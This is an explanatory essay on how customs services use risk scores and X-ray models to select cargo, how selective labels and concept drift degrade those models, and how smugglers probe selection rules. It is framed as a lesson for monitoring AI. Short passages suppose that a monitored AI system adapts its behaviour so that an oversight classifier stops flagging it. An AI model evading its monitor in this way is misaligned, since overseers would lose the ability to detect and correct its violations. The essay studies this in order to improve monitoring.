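# Adaptive Smugglers and Screening Models at the Border, and What They Imply for Monitoring AI

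## How goods are selected and inspected at a border

Customs services collect duties and taxes on goods entering and leaving a country, enforce bans and safety rules, and look for smuggled goods such as drugs, weapons and untaxed cigarettes. Officers cannot open every shipment because there are too many, so most services examine a small share and release the rest based on paperwork. Software now does much of this selection. Statistical models and written rules rank incoming goods by how suspicious they look, and image-recognition programs search X-ray images of containers, trucks and railway wagons for objects that do not match the declared cargo.

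Smugglers who work out which goods customs examines can send the next load by another route or under another company's name. A model trained on last year's seizures may then flag patterns that smugglers no longer follow. Developers who use one AI model to monitor another may face a similar problem, since the monitored model may change its behaviour in response to the monitor. Judging how far the comparison holds requires some knowledge of border screening, starting with the path of a single consignment (the set of goods that one customs declaration covers).

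### From declaration to release

Suppose a container of air fresheners is bound by sea for a port in the European Union. Customs learns of it before it arrives, because businesses that bring goods into or through the EU must file an entry summary declaration containing safety and security data. Customs uses these data to analyse the risk of all goods, according to the European Commission's *Import Control System 2* page. For air cargo, a leaflet from Romania's tax administration, ANAF (2020), lists the possible replies: customs can ask for more information, ask the operator to screen the cargo, forbid loading, or report that the assessment is complete. According to the business guidance *Making an entry summary declaration*, UK customs uses the same kind of declaration to select imports for control on arrival and, for deep-sea containers only, to decide which shipments must not be loaded.

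The importer then files a customs declaration giving the tariff code, value and origin of the goods. Software combines these data with what customs already knows about the companies involved to produce a risk score, which ranks consignments by suspected illegality. The software calculates the score using written rules or a trained model. The selection rule is everything that determines which consignments officers examine, including the risk score, score thresholds, exemptions and random draws.

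The selection rule assigns the container to a lane. MTF Counsel, a Philippine law firm, describes the four colour-coded lanes that customs there uses under a memorandum order of September 2020. Green means immediate release, yellow means a review of the documents, orange means an X-ray scan with a physical examination if necessary, and red means a physical examination. The criteria need to keep undervalued goods and contraband out of the green lane without sending so much cargo to orange and red that the port clogs and lawful importers pay for the delay.

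*Artificial intelligence-based X-ray image analytics solution* (Utpat, Dhamanikar and Vijayakumar, 2026) describes how X-ray images of cargo are inspected in India, where a national targeting centre sets the rules that select cargo for scanning. One model estimates whether the load is as uniform as the declared description implies, another locates individual objects, and a third checks for a weight that does not fit the declared goods. The officer studies the image alongside the models' results, then marks it "suspicious" or "not suspicious". The article lists several detections, including cigarettes in cargo declared only as air fresheners.

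A suspicious image normally leads to a physical examination, and the officer records the result. That record decides the importer's case and may also become training data for the next version of the model. Consignments that customs releases unopened leave no comparable record, so smuggling statistics reflect where inspectors look. For example, Ian Saunders, Secretary General of the World Customs Organization (WCO), writes in WCO News' *Protecting Society* (2026) that post and express parcels account for 44.8% of all cases in the WCO's global seizure database, partly because the organisation's main enforcement operations concentrate on parcels.

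### Duty evasion and hidden contraband

An importer who evades duty usually brings in lawful goods and pays too little on them, by declaring a price below the true one (undervaluation) or a tariff code that carries a lower duty (misclassification). The container may hold roughly what the paperwork describes, and the evidence is in prices, invoices, company accounts and sometimes the chemistry of the product. Much of this evidence is still available after the goods are released, so customs can check it later. Lithuanian Customs' *2025 Annual Report* records checks on the declarations for 15,648 consignments, part of the service's controls on value and tariff treatment, which led to EUR 22.9 million in additional tax. The service's laboratory examined 3,114 samples that year, and the tariff code changed for about 80% of the goods sampled. The share is probably this high because of how officers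 choose what to send to the laboratory, so it is weak evidence of how common misclassification is. That year the service also introduced a machine-learning model that assesses whether declared values are reliable and calculates how much extra duty might be due.

Contraband can travel under a flawless declaration, so the most direct evidence of it is physical, such as a dense patch in a uniform load or a cavity in a chassis. China Customs has found 622 kilograms of cocaine inside wood blocks from Ecuador and almost five tonnes of pangolin scales in a shipment of mica plate. Once such a load leaves the port, it disperses, and a later audit of the importer's books will find little. Evidence can also come from sources other than scans. In Lithuania in 2025, criminal intelligence led to 81% of the cigarette smuggling cases that customs detected, and about 70% of the tobacco products seized were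 found inland.

The two are not entirely separate. Pekassa Nsangou (2026), in *Scanner inspection of containers*, shows X-ray images from the port of Douala in Cameroon of two containers full of squared logs, which the exporter had declared as sawn timber to obtain an exemption from duty and tax. Squared logs and sawn timber have different shapes, so a scanner could reveal the false description, but it could not reveal that a telephone cost twice the price on the invoice. A model that works well against hidden drugs may therefore do nothing to protect revenue, and if a customs service reports one combined figure for "irregularities", readers can't tell which problem its software has helped with.

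### Four rates and a worked example

Accounts of screening commonly use four rates. The inspection rate (q) is the share of consignments, overall or within a group, that customs examines. The detection probability (d) is the chance that an examination will find contraband or fraud if it is present. The false alarm rate is the share of lawful consignments that a screening step flags. The hit rate, which machine-learning researchers call precision, is the share of examined consignments that prove to be illegal.

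Real inspection rates can be very low. EU customs authorities checked 65 of every million imported items for compliance with product rules in 2025, according to *EU customs*, a report on European Commission figures in the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore. Of 387,588 inspections, 205,888 led customs to suspend the release of the goods and 58,391 ended in a final refusal. The hit rate is therefore 53% if a suspension counts as a hit, and 15% if only a final refusal does. Utpat and colleagues instead measure the share of the AI models' predictions that lead officers to an irregularity. They report that this share has risen but don't say by how much.

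An invented example shows how the rates combine. One million consignments pass through a scanner, and 2,000 of them contain contraband. The scanner flags 90% of those 2,000 and mistakenly flags 5% of the rest.

| | Contraband | Lawful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,800 | 49,900 | 51,700 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 948,100 | 948,300 |
| Total | 2,000 | 998,000 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 51,700 flagged consignments, 1,800 contain contraband, or 3.5%. Officers would have to open about 29 containers for each find, even if their own search never missed anything. The reason is the base rate, the share of all consignments that contain contraband. Lawful consignments outnumber the others by 499 to 1, so a small fraction of them swamps a large fraction of the illegal ones. With b for the base rate and f for the false alarm rate, and assuming that officers examine everything the scanner flags,

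hit rate = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f).

In this example, b is 0.002, d is 0.9 and f is 0.05. A perfect detector (d = 1) with the same false alarm rate would raise the hit rate only to 3.9%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1%, with d still at 0.9, would raise it to 15.3%.

The scanner is useful even though only 3.5% of the containers it flags hold contraband. If port staff have time to open 10,000 containers, they can expect to find contraband in about 20 if they choose at random from all traffic, and in about 348 if they choose from the flagged containers. Accuracy, a figure that vendors and customs services like to quote, measures neither the hit rate nor the improvement over random selection. This scanner classifies 95% of consignments correctly, but a broken one that never flagged anything would score higher, at 99.8%.

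Most ports use a risk score to choose which consignments to scan. Suppose the score selects 100,000 consignments that contain half of the contraband, and the scanner performs as before. It flags 5,850 consignments, of which 900 contain contraband, a hit rate of 15.4%. Officers' work becomes far more productive, but the hit rate doesn't account for the 1,000 loads of contraband that were never scanned. Any smuggler who can tell which features keep a consignment from being selected can avoid the scanner, however accurate it is.

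### A deployed system: Lithuania's DIRVA

Lithuania's border with Belarus and Russia is part of the EU's external border. When all its border posts are open, customs there has around 1,000 X-ray images of trucks and railway wagons to analyse each day, according to *Smarter Screening*, a World Trade Organization case study. A train can have about 60 wagons, each with its own documents, and analysts have up to 30 minutes for the whole train, or half a minute per wagon. Scanning is quick. The scanner at Kena railway station can image trains moving at up to 60 kilometres an hour, as the public broadcaster LRT (2022) reported when it came into service. The delay came afterwards, because analysts matched scans to declarations by hand, comparing wagon numbers, documents and scanning dates. They also had to judge the quality of each image and review every one without knowing in advance which would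 need time. A matching error could send officers to the wrong wagon and let the suspicious one continue.

DIRVA, which the service built with the Lithuanian company Novian, takes over the preliminary work. When a vehicle or wagon passes the scanner, the system opens a case and checks whether the image is usable. If it isn't, the system reports why a new scan is needed. It then identifies the type of vehicle, with nine categories for railway wagons, and selects an algorithm for that type. Next it extracts the wagon number from the images, compares the two sides of the wagon where both are available, and finds the matching declaration, using the scanning date as a further check. After these steps, it searches the X-ray image for anomalies. It gives a risk score as a percentage, draws a box around any object that may be undeclared, and ranks the vehicles or wagons by risk.

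Analysts at headquarters work from that ranking. They decide whether to repeat a scan and whether officers should open the wagon; DIRVA makes no binding decisions. The results of physical inspections go back into the system, where analysts can use them to evaluate performance and train later models. The database also keeps the algorithms' metrics and a log of users' actions in each case. This division of labour is sensible, but it does not make the score neutral, because analysts working down a ranked list under time pressure will presumably give less attention to the wagons at the bottom, even if no rule exempts those wagons from review.

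Lithuanian Customs signed the contract on 30 October 2023, after eight tenders, according to the EU procurement notice in TED (2023). Development and implementation took about two years and cost about EUR 2.2 million, including tax, warranty and maintenance. Use of the system depends on politics as well as software, since several road checkpoints have closed. In 2025 Customs scanned 76,846 of the 161,758 rail cars that entered from Russia and Belarus (48%). It also scanned 101,728 of the 582,630 road vehicles that crossed those borders (17%), including every loaded freight vehicle entering the country. Together that is about 490 scans a day, roughly half the load the WTO gives for a fully open border. Opening a wagon is a further step, and Customs uses the ranking to help choose which wagons to open.

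### Other deployments

China runs screening on a much larger scale. The WCO's *Case study on the adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2026) draws on a study mission in late 2024 and describes TianXuan, a system that China Customs put into operation at 260 ports in November 2023. TianXuan learns from past declarations and inspection results, scores each new declaration in real time, and orders inspections automatically. Its first generation, in 2017, had 13 risk indicators; by the time of the mission there were 105, covering matters from tax to drugs and intellectual property. Separate image models compare scans with declared goods and check whether containers declared empty are empty. China Customs says these models are about as accurate as officers with two to three years of experience, and that some offices now need 57% fewer staff for the work. These figures are the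 customs service's own, since the case study compiles what its hosts told the mission. They also don't include the ratio of false alarms to finds, which, judging by the worked example, seems more informative.

Douala, by contrast, scans almost all imports and exports. The port used a mobile scanner for high-risk containers until the government decided in 2016 on systematic scanning. It now has four fixed scanners, each able to process up to 100 containers an hour, and software compares the images with the manifest and the declaration. Pekassa Nsangou reports that scanner images led to almost 90% of the corrected declarations in one of the port's customs sectors in 2025. One would expect a high share where nearly every container is scanned, and the figure does not show how much the images missed. Near-total scanning stops smugglers from avoiding the scanner by making their cargo look low-risk,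 but customs must still choose which images to look at again and which containers to open.

### Drift and strategic adaptation

Every model in this account is trained on past data, and the traffic changes. Concept drift is any change over time in the data, or in how the data relate to illegality, whatever its cause. For example, the number of items released for free circulation in the EU grew from 1.5 billion in 2022 to nearly six billion in 2025, as Il Sole 24 Ore reports, almost entirely because of online shopping from outside the EU. The inspection rate for product compliance fell over the same period from 203 to 65 per million items, although the European Commission's *Large scale EU customs control action* (2026) states that the number of controls rises every year. A model trained on the imports of 2022 would now be applied to a very different population of goods and sellers, even though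 most of those shoppers and sellers were not trying to defeat a risk score.

Strategic adaptation is a narrower term for changes that offenders make in their behaviour because of the selection rule or the detector. China Customs tracks one form of it with TianJi, a system that maps the links between companies, people and vehicles. It includes a function that the WCO case study calls "drift tracking". After an inspection at a port exposes a gang, officers add the gang to a watch list. If the gang then switches to a new company, the software looks for the connection and monitors the risk that the new company will try the same thing at another port. Despite the function's name, this is strategic adaptation, because the gang switches in response to being caught. The case study is evidence that customs officers take this behaviour seriously enough to build software against it, but it does not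 report how often gangs do it.

Strategic adaptation produces concept drift, and in the data it can look like drift from ordinary causes. The parcel trade may contain both. Most of its growth is ordinary commerce, but MTF Counsel warns that Philippine importers may split commercial shipments into parcels below the duty-free threshold of PHP 10,000 (about USD 170) to escape the scrutiny that bulk imports receive. A model retrained on recent data can catch up with changes in shopping habits, because shoppers are not trying to evade it. Offenders, however, can adapt again after the retraining, and they have reason to move to places where customs makes few inspections and so collects little evidence of the change.

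Border screening interests people who monitor AI systems because they face a similar problem. Some developers use oversight classifiers, models that read an AI system's outputs, reasoning or actions and flag those that need review. As at a border, the volume of activity is enormous and mostly harmless, violations are rare, and reviewers can examine only a small share of what is flagged. An AI system may also change its behaviour in response to the monitor, for instance if its training rewards outputs that the classifier doesn't flag. Customs services have watched offenders respond to enforcement for far longer than anyone has watched AI systems respond to a classifier.

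## How risk-scoring models learn from the inspections they choose

A risk-scoring model learns from consignments that officers have examined, and officers mostly examine the consignments that an earlier version of the model ranked highest. Kim, Mai and colleagues (2020), in *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection*, set out this loop as an algorithm that repeats every week:

1. Analysts train the model on the results of past inspections.
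2. The model gives each of the week's new declarations a risk score.
3. Officers examine as many consignments as they have time for, starting at the top of the ranked list.
4. They record whether each one was fraudulent and how much extra duty it owed.
5. Analysts add these results to the training data, and the cycle starts again.

Consignments ranked too low to be inspected add nothing to the training data, and in most countries they are the great majority. *GraphFC* (Singh, Tsai and colleagues, 2023) plotted physical inspection rates for 90 countries. About 40% of the countries examined less than 5% of consignments, and about 60% examined less than 10%.

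### Selective labels

Machine-learning researchers call the recorded truth about a case its label. Customs learns the truth only about consignments that someone chose to examine, so it has selective labels, and the model has to extrapolate to all other consignments.

Suppose 10,000 declarations arrive each week and officers can examine 1,000. One week, 100 of the declarations come from a new scheme in which recently registered firms undervalue a product with no history of fraud. The model's training data contain no examples of such fraud, so it ranks all 100 below the cut-off and customs releases them unexamined. The next training set therefore contains nothing about the scheme, the retrained model gives similar consignments equally low scores, and this can continue indefinitely. Officers can't detect the problem from the hit rate because it covers only examined consignments, and it may rise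 as the model gets better at recognising familiar frauds.

How analysts prepare the data can make this worse. In *DATE*, Kim, Tsai and colleagues (2020) rank importers by past fraud rate, then give the worst tenth a risk indicator of 1 and everyone else a 0. An importer with no inspections would presumably get the same 0 as one with a long record of clean inspections.

Other investigators have the same difficulty. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) lists selection bias in labels among the research problems for online shops, and insurers meet it when they decide which claims to investigate. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, used the insurance case to ask whether a model that always sends investigators to the top of the list will eventually learn the truth. In their main simulation each claim has two characteristics,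 x₁ and x₂, both between 0 and 1, and

probability of fraud = g(θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂), where g(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)).

The insurer starts with a guess at the unknown weights θ₁ and θ₂, investigates one claim at a time, and updates its estimate by Bayes' rule after each result. A selection strategy is consistent if the estimate settles on the true weights as investigations accumulate. In each of the 50 runs, the true weights were 1 and 1, the starting guess was 2 and 1, and the insurer investigated 1,000 claims.

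Always investigating the most suspicious claim led to the wrong weights. The insurer picked a claim with x₁ = x₂ = 1 every time, so the results depended only on the sum of the two weights. Weights of 1.5 and 0.5 fit those results as well as the true weights of 1 and 1, and from that starting guess the estimate should end up near 1.5 and 0.5. The insurer would then correctly estimate that 88% of the claims it investigates are fraudulent, but it would rate a claim with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 at 62% when the true figure is 73%. It would never correct this error, because it would only investigate claims with x₁ = x₂ = 1.

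A randomised strategy did find the true weights. It gives each claim a chance of investigation proportional to its predicted probability of fraud, so it sometimes investigates claims that seem unlikely to be fraudulent. Revelas and colleagues proved that the insurer can apply Bayes' rule as though it had picked claims at random, so when a strategy fails, the fault lies in the data it collects and not in the updating. They conjecture that a strategy is consistent if the selected claims keep varying enough to separate the effects of the characteristics. Formally, if X is the column vector of a claim's characteristics, the average of XX′ over the selected claims must converge to a fixed, invertible matrix. They have not proved the conjecture, and they have only simulations to show that the randomised strategy works. The result is relevant to customs because the model goes wrong even though fraud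 in the simulation stays the same and nobody is trying to evade the model.

### Trees, networks and graphs

Most of the customs models in this literature build on gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree sorts declarations with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the gross weight exceeds 100 kilograms. Boosting trains small trees one at a time, each to reduce the errors left by the earlier ones, and sums their outputs to get the score. XGBoost is a widely used program for this.

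DATE, which Kim, Tsai and colleagues developed with the WCO and the Nigeria Customs Service, puts a neural network on top of the trees. It first trains 100 trees and notes which branch a declaration follows in each one. A branch combines several conditions, for instance a weight over 100 kilograms and a quantity over five. DATE represents every branch, importer and tariff code as a list of 16 numbers, which it adjusts during training. Attention layers, parts of a network that learn how much weight to give each input, then combine the branches in a way that depends on who is importing and what. The network has two outputs, the probability of fraud and the extra duty that an inspection would bring in. Training minimises

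L = L_cls + αL_rev + λ‖Θ‖²,

where L_cls is the error in classifying fraud, L_rev is the error in predicting revenue, and the last term discourages large parameters so that the network doesn't memorise its training data. Kim, Tsai and colleagues set α to 10.

DATE was trained mainly on Nigerian declarations from 2013 to 2016 and tested on those from 2017, of which 2.24% were fraudulent. The revenue columns below show the share of all recoverable duty that officers would collect.

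| Ranking method | Hit rate, top 1% | Revenue, top 1% | Hit rate, top 5% | Revenue, top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared price | 2.8% | 15.2% | 2.1% | 35.0% |
| Importer's past fraud rate | 11.4% | 4.4% | 6.5% | 13.2% |
| Isolation forest (how unusual a declaration is) | 5.6% | 14.3% | 5.7% | 40.6% |
| XGBoost | 90.0% | 24.6% | 32.2% | 57.2% |
| DATE, by fraud probability | 92.7% | 45.0% | 38.8% | 84.4% |
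| DATE, by predicted revenue | 82.3% | 49.3% | 38.7% | 84.6% |

DATE finds only a few more frauds than XGBoost in the top 1%, but the ones it finds are worth much more. The 92.7% hit rate and the 49.3% of revenue appear together in the paper's abstract, but they come from different rankings.

The data also have a flaw. Nigerian officers correct the value of an import when they find it undervalued, and because of a technical fault, the researchers received the corrected values for fraudulent imports instead of the ones importers had declared. A model could therefore have learned to recognise the correction. Kim, Tsai and colleagues tested for this by multiplying the values and taxes of fraudulent imports by 0.6. The hit rate in the top 1% barely changed, and the revenue from the top 5% fell from 84% to 78%. This is somewhat reassuring, but multiplying values and taxes by the same number leaves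 the ratio of tax to value and similar ratios unchanged, and the model uses those too. The WCO has since offered DATE to its members, who can run it on declarations from their own clearance systems.

GraphFC addresses the shortage of labels. It links each declaration to others that share its importer or tariff code. It first trains on all declarations, inspected or not, so that linked ones get similar representations, and then it learns from the labels. Singh and colleagues tested it on data from three countries with 95% of the labels hidden. In the country with the largest gain, GraphFC had a hit rate of 40% among the 1% of declarations ranked riskiest, compared with 15% for both DATE and XGBoost. For importers absent from that country's training data, the hit rates were 54% for GraphFC and 7% for DATE. In another country, GraphFC and DATE tied at 4.5%, and DATE did better on new importers.

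However, Singh and colleagues chose at random which 5% of labels to keep, which gave them a small but unbiased sample of the traffic. A customs service that examines 5% of consignments has labels only for those its selection rule favoured. The experiment therefore shows how GraphFC performs with few labels, but it does not test the effect of selective inspection.

Some recent customs studies don't use inspection labels. In *Pattern Recognition of Ozone-Depleting Substance Exports in Global Trade Data*, Bin Ramli (2025) searched 100,000 trade records for unusual sizes, unusual prices and vague descriptions, and marked 1,288 shipments as priorities for customs. Past inspection choices can't bias such a ranking, but its hit rate can't be measured without inspection results. One of the methods used was an isolation forest, which was far worse at identifying fraud in the Nigerian data than a model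 trained on labels. In *Pattern Recognition of Scrap Plastic Misclassification in Global Trade Data*, Bin Ramli (2025) reports 93.75% accuracy in flagging trade that may hide plastic scrap under the codes of more valuable plastics. The model uses UN trade statistics, which record what traders declared, not what inspectors found, so the accuracy figure presumably measures agreement with the study's own definition of high risk.

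### Reserving inspections for exploration

Exploitation means examining the consignments that look most suspicious, and exploration means examining others to learn. Under a hybrid rule, officers use (1 − k)n of their n inspections for exploitation and kn for exploration, where k is the exploration share. Many customs services already check some consignments at random, which can also deter fraud and help them measure how much of it goes unnoticed.

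In the example of the undetected scheme, a k of 10% would send officers to the 900 highest-scoring consignments and to 100 drawn at random from the other 9,100. If an examination always reveals the fraud, officers have about a 67% chance of finding at least one of the scheme's 100 consignments in the first week, and about a 99% chance within four weeks. A scheme of only five consignments a week would run for 18 weeks on average before the first find, and it may take several finds before the model raises the scores of similar goods.

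Kim, Mai and colleagues tested the hybrid rule on old declarations from three African countries, which they call M, N and T. Customs there had inspected nearly every consignment, so almost all the true labels were on file. The simulation starts with a month of labelled data and an inspection rate of 100%, then lowers the rate by ten percentage points a week until it reaches 10%. From then on, the model receives only the labels of the consignments that the rule selects. The researchers measured normalised revenue, which is the extra duty found divided by the most that the same number of inspections could have found.

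DATE alone achieved a normalised revenue of 0.156 in country T. When officers instead chose a tenth of their inspections at random, revenue rose to 0.567. It rose only slightly in the other two countries, from 0.596 to 0.615 in M and from 0.832 to 0.840 in N.

The difference in country T came from which importers were examined. Over five years, both rules selected 410,949 consignments. Those selected by the pure exploitation rule came from 1,392 importers, out of about 133,000 in the data. The hybrid rule explored goods from 8,744 importers, and the resulting data led the model to pick suspicious consignments from 7,944 importers. The hybrid rule passed over about 255,000 of the consignments that pure exploitation ranked as most suspicious. Of these, 5.9% were fraudulent, practically the same as the 5.8% among consignments that the hybrid rule alone picked for exploration. The trade had changed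 and the model had not adapted. For example, the main source country for one group of goods changed between 2015 and 2017.

One importer in the simulation made 59 shipments between January 2015 and August 2017 without being inspected, and eight of them were fraudulent. An exploratory check then caught a fraud on goods worth $478, on which $71 in extra duty was owed. After retraining, the model flagged the importer's later shipments, including one worth $83,377 on which $2,387 was owed. Kim, Mai and colleagues count 1,652 importers with a similar pattern of sporadic fraud whose goods the hybrid rule inspected, while pure exploitation inspected goods from 74 of them.

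The researchers also tried more elaborate exploration methods, which favour declarations that differ from one another and for which the model's predictions are uncertain. Some versions also give extra weight to expected revenue. When a hybrid rule used these methods for the tenth of inspections set aside for exploration, normalised revenue in country T reached 0.577 at best, hardly more than with random checks. The methods matter more to a service starting without a useful history. When every inspection went to exploration, the best of them reached 0.495 in country T, against 0.111 for random selection.

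### ADAPT: adjusting the exploration share

The best value of k differs between countries. In a test that Kim, Mai and colleagues ran at week 120, it was 1% in country M and 30% in country T. A customs service can't calculate the best value in advance, because it would need the labels of consignments it never examined. *Customs Fraud Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (Mai, Hoang and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method called ADAPT that chooses a new k every week. ADAPT uses XGBoost for exploitation and random selection for exploration, and it uses two signals to decide how to divide inspections between exploitation and exploration.

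The drift score measures how far this week's declarations differ from those of the previous four weeks. ADAPT uses DATE's encoder to turn each declaration into a point with 16 coordinates, which gives one cloud of points for the past month and another for the new week. It then calculates the earth mover's distance between them. If the clouds were piles of earth, this would be the least work (mass multiplied by distance) needed to reshape one pile into the other. To get a score between 0 and 1, ADAPT divides by an upper limit:

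s = earth mover's distance / (mean distance of old points from the origin + mean distance of new points from the origin).

The denominator is an upper limit on the earth mover's distance because the mass could always be moved through the origin. For example, with one coordinate instead of 16, suppose all of last month's declarations lie at 2, and this week's are split evenly between 2 and 4. Half the mass has to move a distance of 2, so the earth mover's distance is 1. The mean distances from the origin are 2 and 3, so s is 1/(2 + 3), or 0.2.

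The performance signal comes from a bandit algorithm. The name refers to a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown payouts, who must decide which to play while still learning about them. ADAPT's 21 "machines" are exploration shares of 0, 5%, 10% and so on up to 100%. Its algorithm, EXP3.S, gives each share i a weight w(i) and draws one every week with probability

p(i) = ε/21 + (1 − ε) × w(i) / (sum of all weights), with ε = 0.1.

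The ε term gives every share some chance of being chosen. After the week's inspections, the algorithm calculates a reward R = (h − h̄)/h, where h is the week's hit rate and h̄ is a running average of past hit rates in which recent weeks count more. It then multiplies the weight of the share it used by e^(ηR/p(i)), with η = 3. An above-average hit rate therefore makes that share more likely to be chosen in future, and dividing by p(i) compensates for the fact that some shares are rarely chosen. The algorithm also adds a small amount to every weight, so that a share that did badly two years ago can recover if conditions change.

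ADAPT combines the signals with a filter. It sets the probability of every exploration share more than 0.25 away from the drift score to zero, rescales the remaining probabilities and draws a share from them. When the drift score s is 0.2, the choice narrows to the ten shares from 0 to 45%.

Mai and colleagues ran ADAPT on data from M, N and T and from a fourth African country, C. They set the inspection rate at 10%, except in M, where they used 2% because fraud there was rare and so easy to spot that many methods would have scored perfectly at 10%. The last four columns below show normalised hit rates (the hit rate divided by the highest possible with that many inspections) over the final six months of each dataset. For "Best fixed k", the researchers tried every multiple of 10% and picked the share that did best over those same months, so it benefits from hindsight.

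| Country | Years | Declarations | Fraud rate | Inspection rate | Random only | Exploitation only | ADAPT | Best fixed k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 2013–2016 | 0.42 million | 1.6% | 2% | 0.023 | 0.964 | 0.870 | 0.964 (k = 0) |
| C | 2016–2019 | 1.90 million | 1.7% | 10% | 0.102 | 0.264 | 0.298 | 0.299 (k = 20%) |
| N | 2013–2017 | 1.93 million | 4.1% | 10% | 0.100 | 0.874 | 0.857 | 0.874 (k = 0) |
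| T | 2015–2019 | 4.17 million | 8.2% | 10% | 0.100 | 0.096 | 0.391 | 0.447 (k = 10%) |

In country T, a model that always chose the most suspicious consignments ended up doing no better than random selection, while ADAPT did about four times as well. In M and N, exploration was like insurance that wasn't needed. It lowered the hit rate slightly in N and considerably in M, where ADAPT gave up almost a tenth of the achievable rate.

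The drift score seems to account for most of the method's performance. When Mai and colleagues removed the filter and let the bandit choose among all 21 shares, the result in country C fell to 0.180, well below pure exploitation. When they dropped the bandit and used the drift score itself as the exploration share, results in T and N were as good as with the full method, and only those in M and C were worse. The score is still only a rough guide to the best share. It hovered around 0.3 in country T, where the best fixed share was 10%, and around 0.15 in country M, where the best share was zero.

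ADAPT's advantage was greatest for importers that had not appeared before. In country T, it collected 13.2% of the possible revenue from them, while pure exploitation collected 1.1%.

### The limits of replayed declarations

These experiments depend on unusual data from countries where officers examined nearly every consignment, which lets researchers check what a simulated selection rule would have missed. But because every importer in the data could expect an inspection, the results don't show what frauds the same people would have tried if nine consignments in ten had gone through unopened.

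The simulated rule also can't change how importers behave, so the simulation can't show how they would adapt to it. An importer caught by the rule in March still files the same April declaration as in the original data, and one ignored for two years doesn't grow bolder or tell others. Kim, Mai and colleagues suggest that the importer with 59 shipments mixed honest and fraudulent ones to avoid further inspection, but the eight early frauds have labels because real officers found them at the time. Only the simulated rule missed them. Kim, Tsai and colleagues similarly suggest that fraudsters register under new names to shed their records, citing a higher fraud rate among new importers in Nigeria (2.5%) than among the most active ones (1.6%). That is plausible, but inexperienced or short-lived firms could produce the same gap.

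The experiments therefore measure how selection rules cope with concept drift, not how importers strategically adapt to those rules, and it is hard to say in which direction such adaptation would change the results. Random checks might be more useful against importers who study the selection rule, because nobody can learn to avoid them. They might be less useful if offenders abandon a scheme as soon as one consignment is caught, because the model would then learn an outdated pattern. The labels record undervaluation and other false declarations, so the results also provide little evidence about detecting drugs hidden in honestly described cargo.

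A live trial could go further, and Kim, Tsai and colleagues planned one in three phases at two Nigerian ports. Customs would first compare the model's predictions with inspection results, then show officers the predictions before they inspected, and finally use the predictions to inspect fewer goods. Importers would have a reason to adapt only in the final phase, when some of their goods would pass uninspected. The WCO also announced a comparison using imports through Tin Can Island, one of the two ports. Kim, Mai and colleagues later wrote that a live pilot of DATE had shown them how badly drift could damage it, but they gave no figures.

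One of the exploration methods is meant to address importers who reverse-engineer the model. It switches to random selection when the model's recent revenue performance drops below a threshold, because unreliable predictions may indicate an attack. The simulations do not include such an attack. In a working customs service, performance would also have to be measured on inspected consignments, so fraud in uninspected ones would not trigger the switch. ADAPT's drift score has a related weakness, since it compares only what importers declare. If a smuggler copies the declarations of an established, lawful trade, the new week's declarations resemble the old ones, and the score does not prompt ADAPT to explore more.

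## How smugglers discover the selection rule

The importers in the replayed declarations could not react to a simulated selection rule, but real importers can react to a rule if they find out enough about it. Their main sources are the rules that authorities publish, the treatment of their own past consignments, harmless trial runs, and corrupt officials. Published rules and past experience show which kinds of goods customs seldom examines. An official with access to the system can tell them whether officers will open a particular container. The sources also differ in how long their information stays useful after customs changes the rule.

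### Published rules and past consignments

Part of the selection rule is public because honest traders need to know it. This includes duty-free thresholds for parcels, such as the Philippine one, and the lighter controls for members of trusted-trader programmes. Smugglers can learn just as much from gaps in officers' legal powers. In a parliamentary document on Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's publications site, a member of parliament complains that the authorities may not check empty containers at the depots that store them, and that criminals know it. This is one politician's claim, but a fixed exemption like this would be useful to smugglers.

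A smuggler can learn from a published rule where the inspection rate is low, but not how a model scores the consignments that the rule does not exclude. This knowledge goes out of date when the law changes, though the smuggler can read about the change beforehand. Knowledge of how a port works lasts much longer. The consultancy KPMG interviewed outside experts and customs staff for *De beheersing van corruptierisico’s door de Douane in de Rotterdamse haven* (2021), a study of corruption risks in the port of Rotterdam commissioned by Dutch customs. They said that information about the port's logistics stays relevant for years because the process changes little.

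Importers also learn from what happens to their own goods. Suppose an importer knows that customs opens half of the consignments it considers risky and 2% of the rest, and thinks it is equally likely to be in either group. One unopened consignment raises the probability of being in the low-risk group from 50% to 66%, and five in a row raise it to 97%. The importer has learned that this combination of company, goods and route tends to get through, without learning how the model works. Customs can slow this learning by using checks that importers don't notice. An importer will generally find out that officers have emptied a container, but may never know that a scanner imaged it on a moving train.

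An importer's knowledge of the selection rule can become wrong overnight when customs retrains its model, and the importer won't find out until officers open a consignment. But the knowledge may survive retraining because of selective labels, meaning that customs has labels only for the consignments it opened. The new model learns nothing from the importer's unopened consignments and may well score the next one much as the old model did.

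### Trial runs and the Carnival Booth analysis

A smuggler can avoid risking contraband while learning by sending something harmless first. The best-known analysis of this tactic, *Carnival Booth* (Chakrabarti and Strauss, 2002), examined the Computer Assisted Passenger Screening system (CAPS), which the US Federal Aviation Administration deployed in 1999. CAPS compared airline passengers with a secret profile and gave each a threat index. It flagged the passengers with the highest scores on each flight, somewhere between 3% and 8%, along with a few at random. Flagged passengers could expect bag searches, questions or a separate queue, so they knew that the system had picked them.

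Chakrabarti and Strauss argued that a terrorist group could exploit this by sending a member on a flight with no weapon and no plan to do harm. If the system flags that member, the group tries another, until it finds someone who repeatedly passes without a flag. That person then carries out the attack. They called this method "Carnival Booth", after the fairground stallholder who invites passers-by to step up and see whether they win.

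To compare profiling with random selection, they wrote the probability of arrest as a sum over the ways in which an attacker can meet security:

P(A) = P(A | R) × P(R) + P(A | C) × P(C) + P(A | neither) × P(neither).

Here A is the attacker's arrest, R is random selection for a thorough search, and C is selection by the profile. "Neither" means the attacker gets only the basic screening given to every passenger. Chakrabarti and Strauss assumed that a thorough search catches an armed attacker 75% of the time, that basic screening does so 25% of the time, and that the airport has enough staff to search 8% of passengers thoroughly.

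If the airport picks all 8% at random, trial runs are useless and the probability of arrest is

0.75 × 0.08 + 0.25 × 0.92 = 29%.

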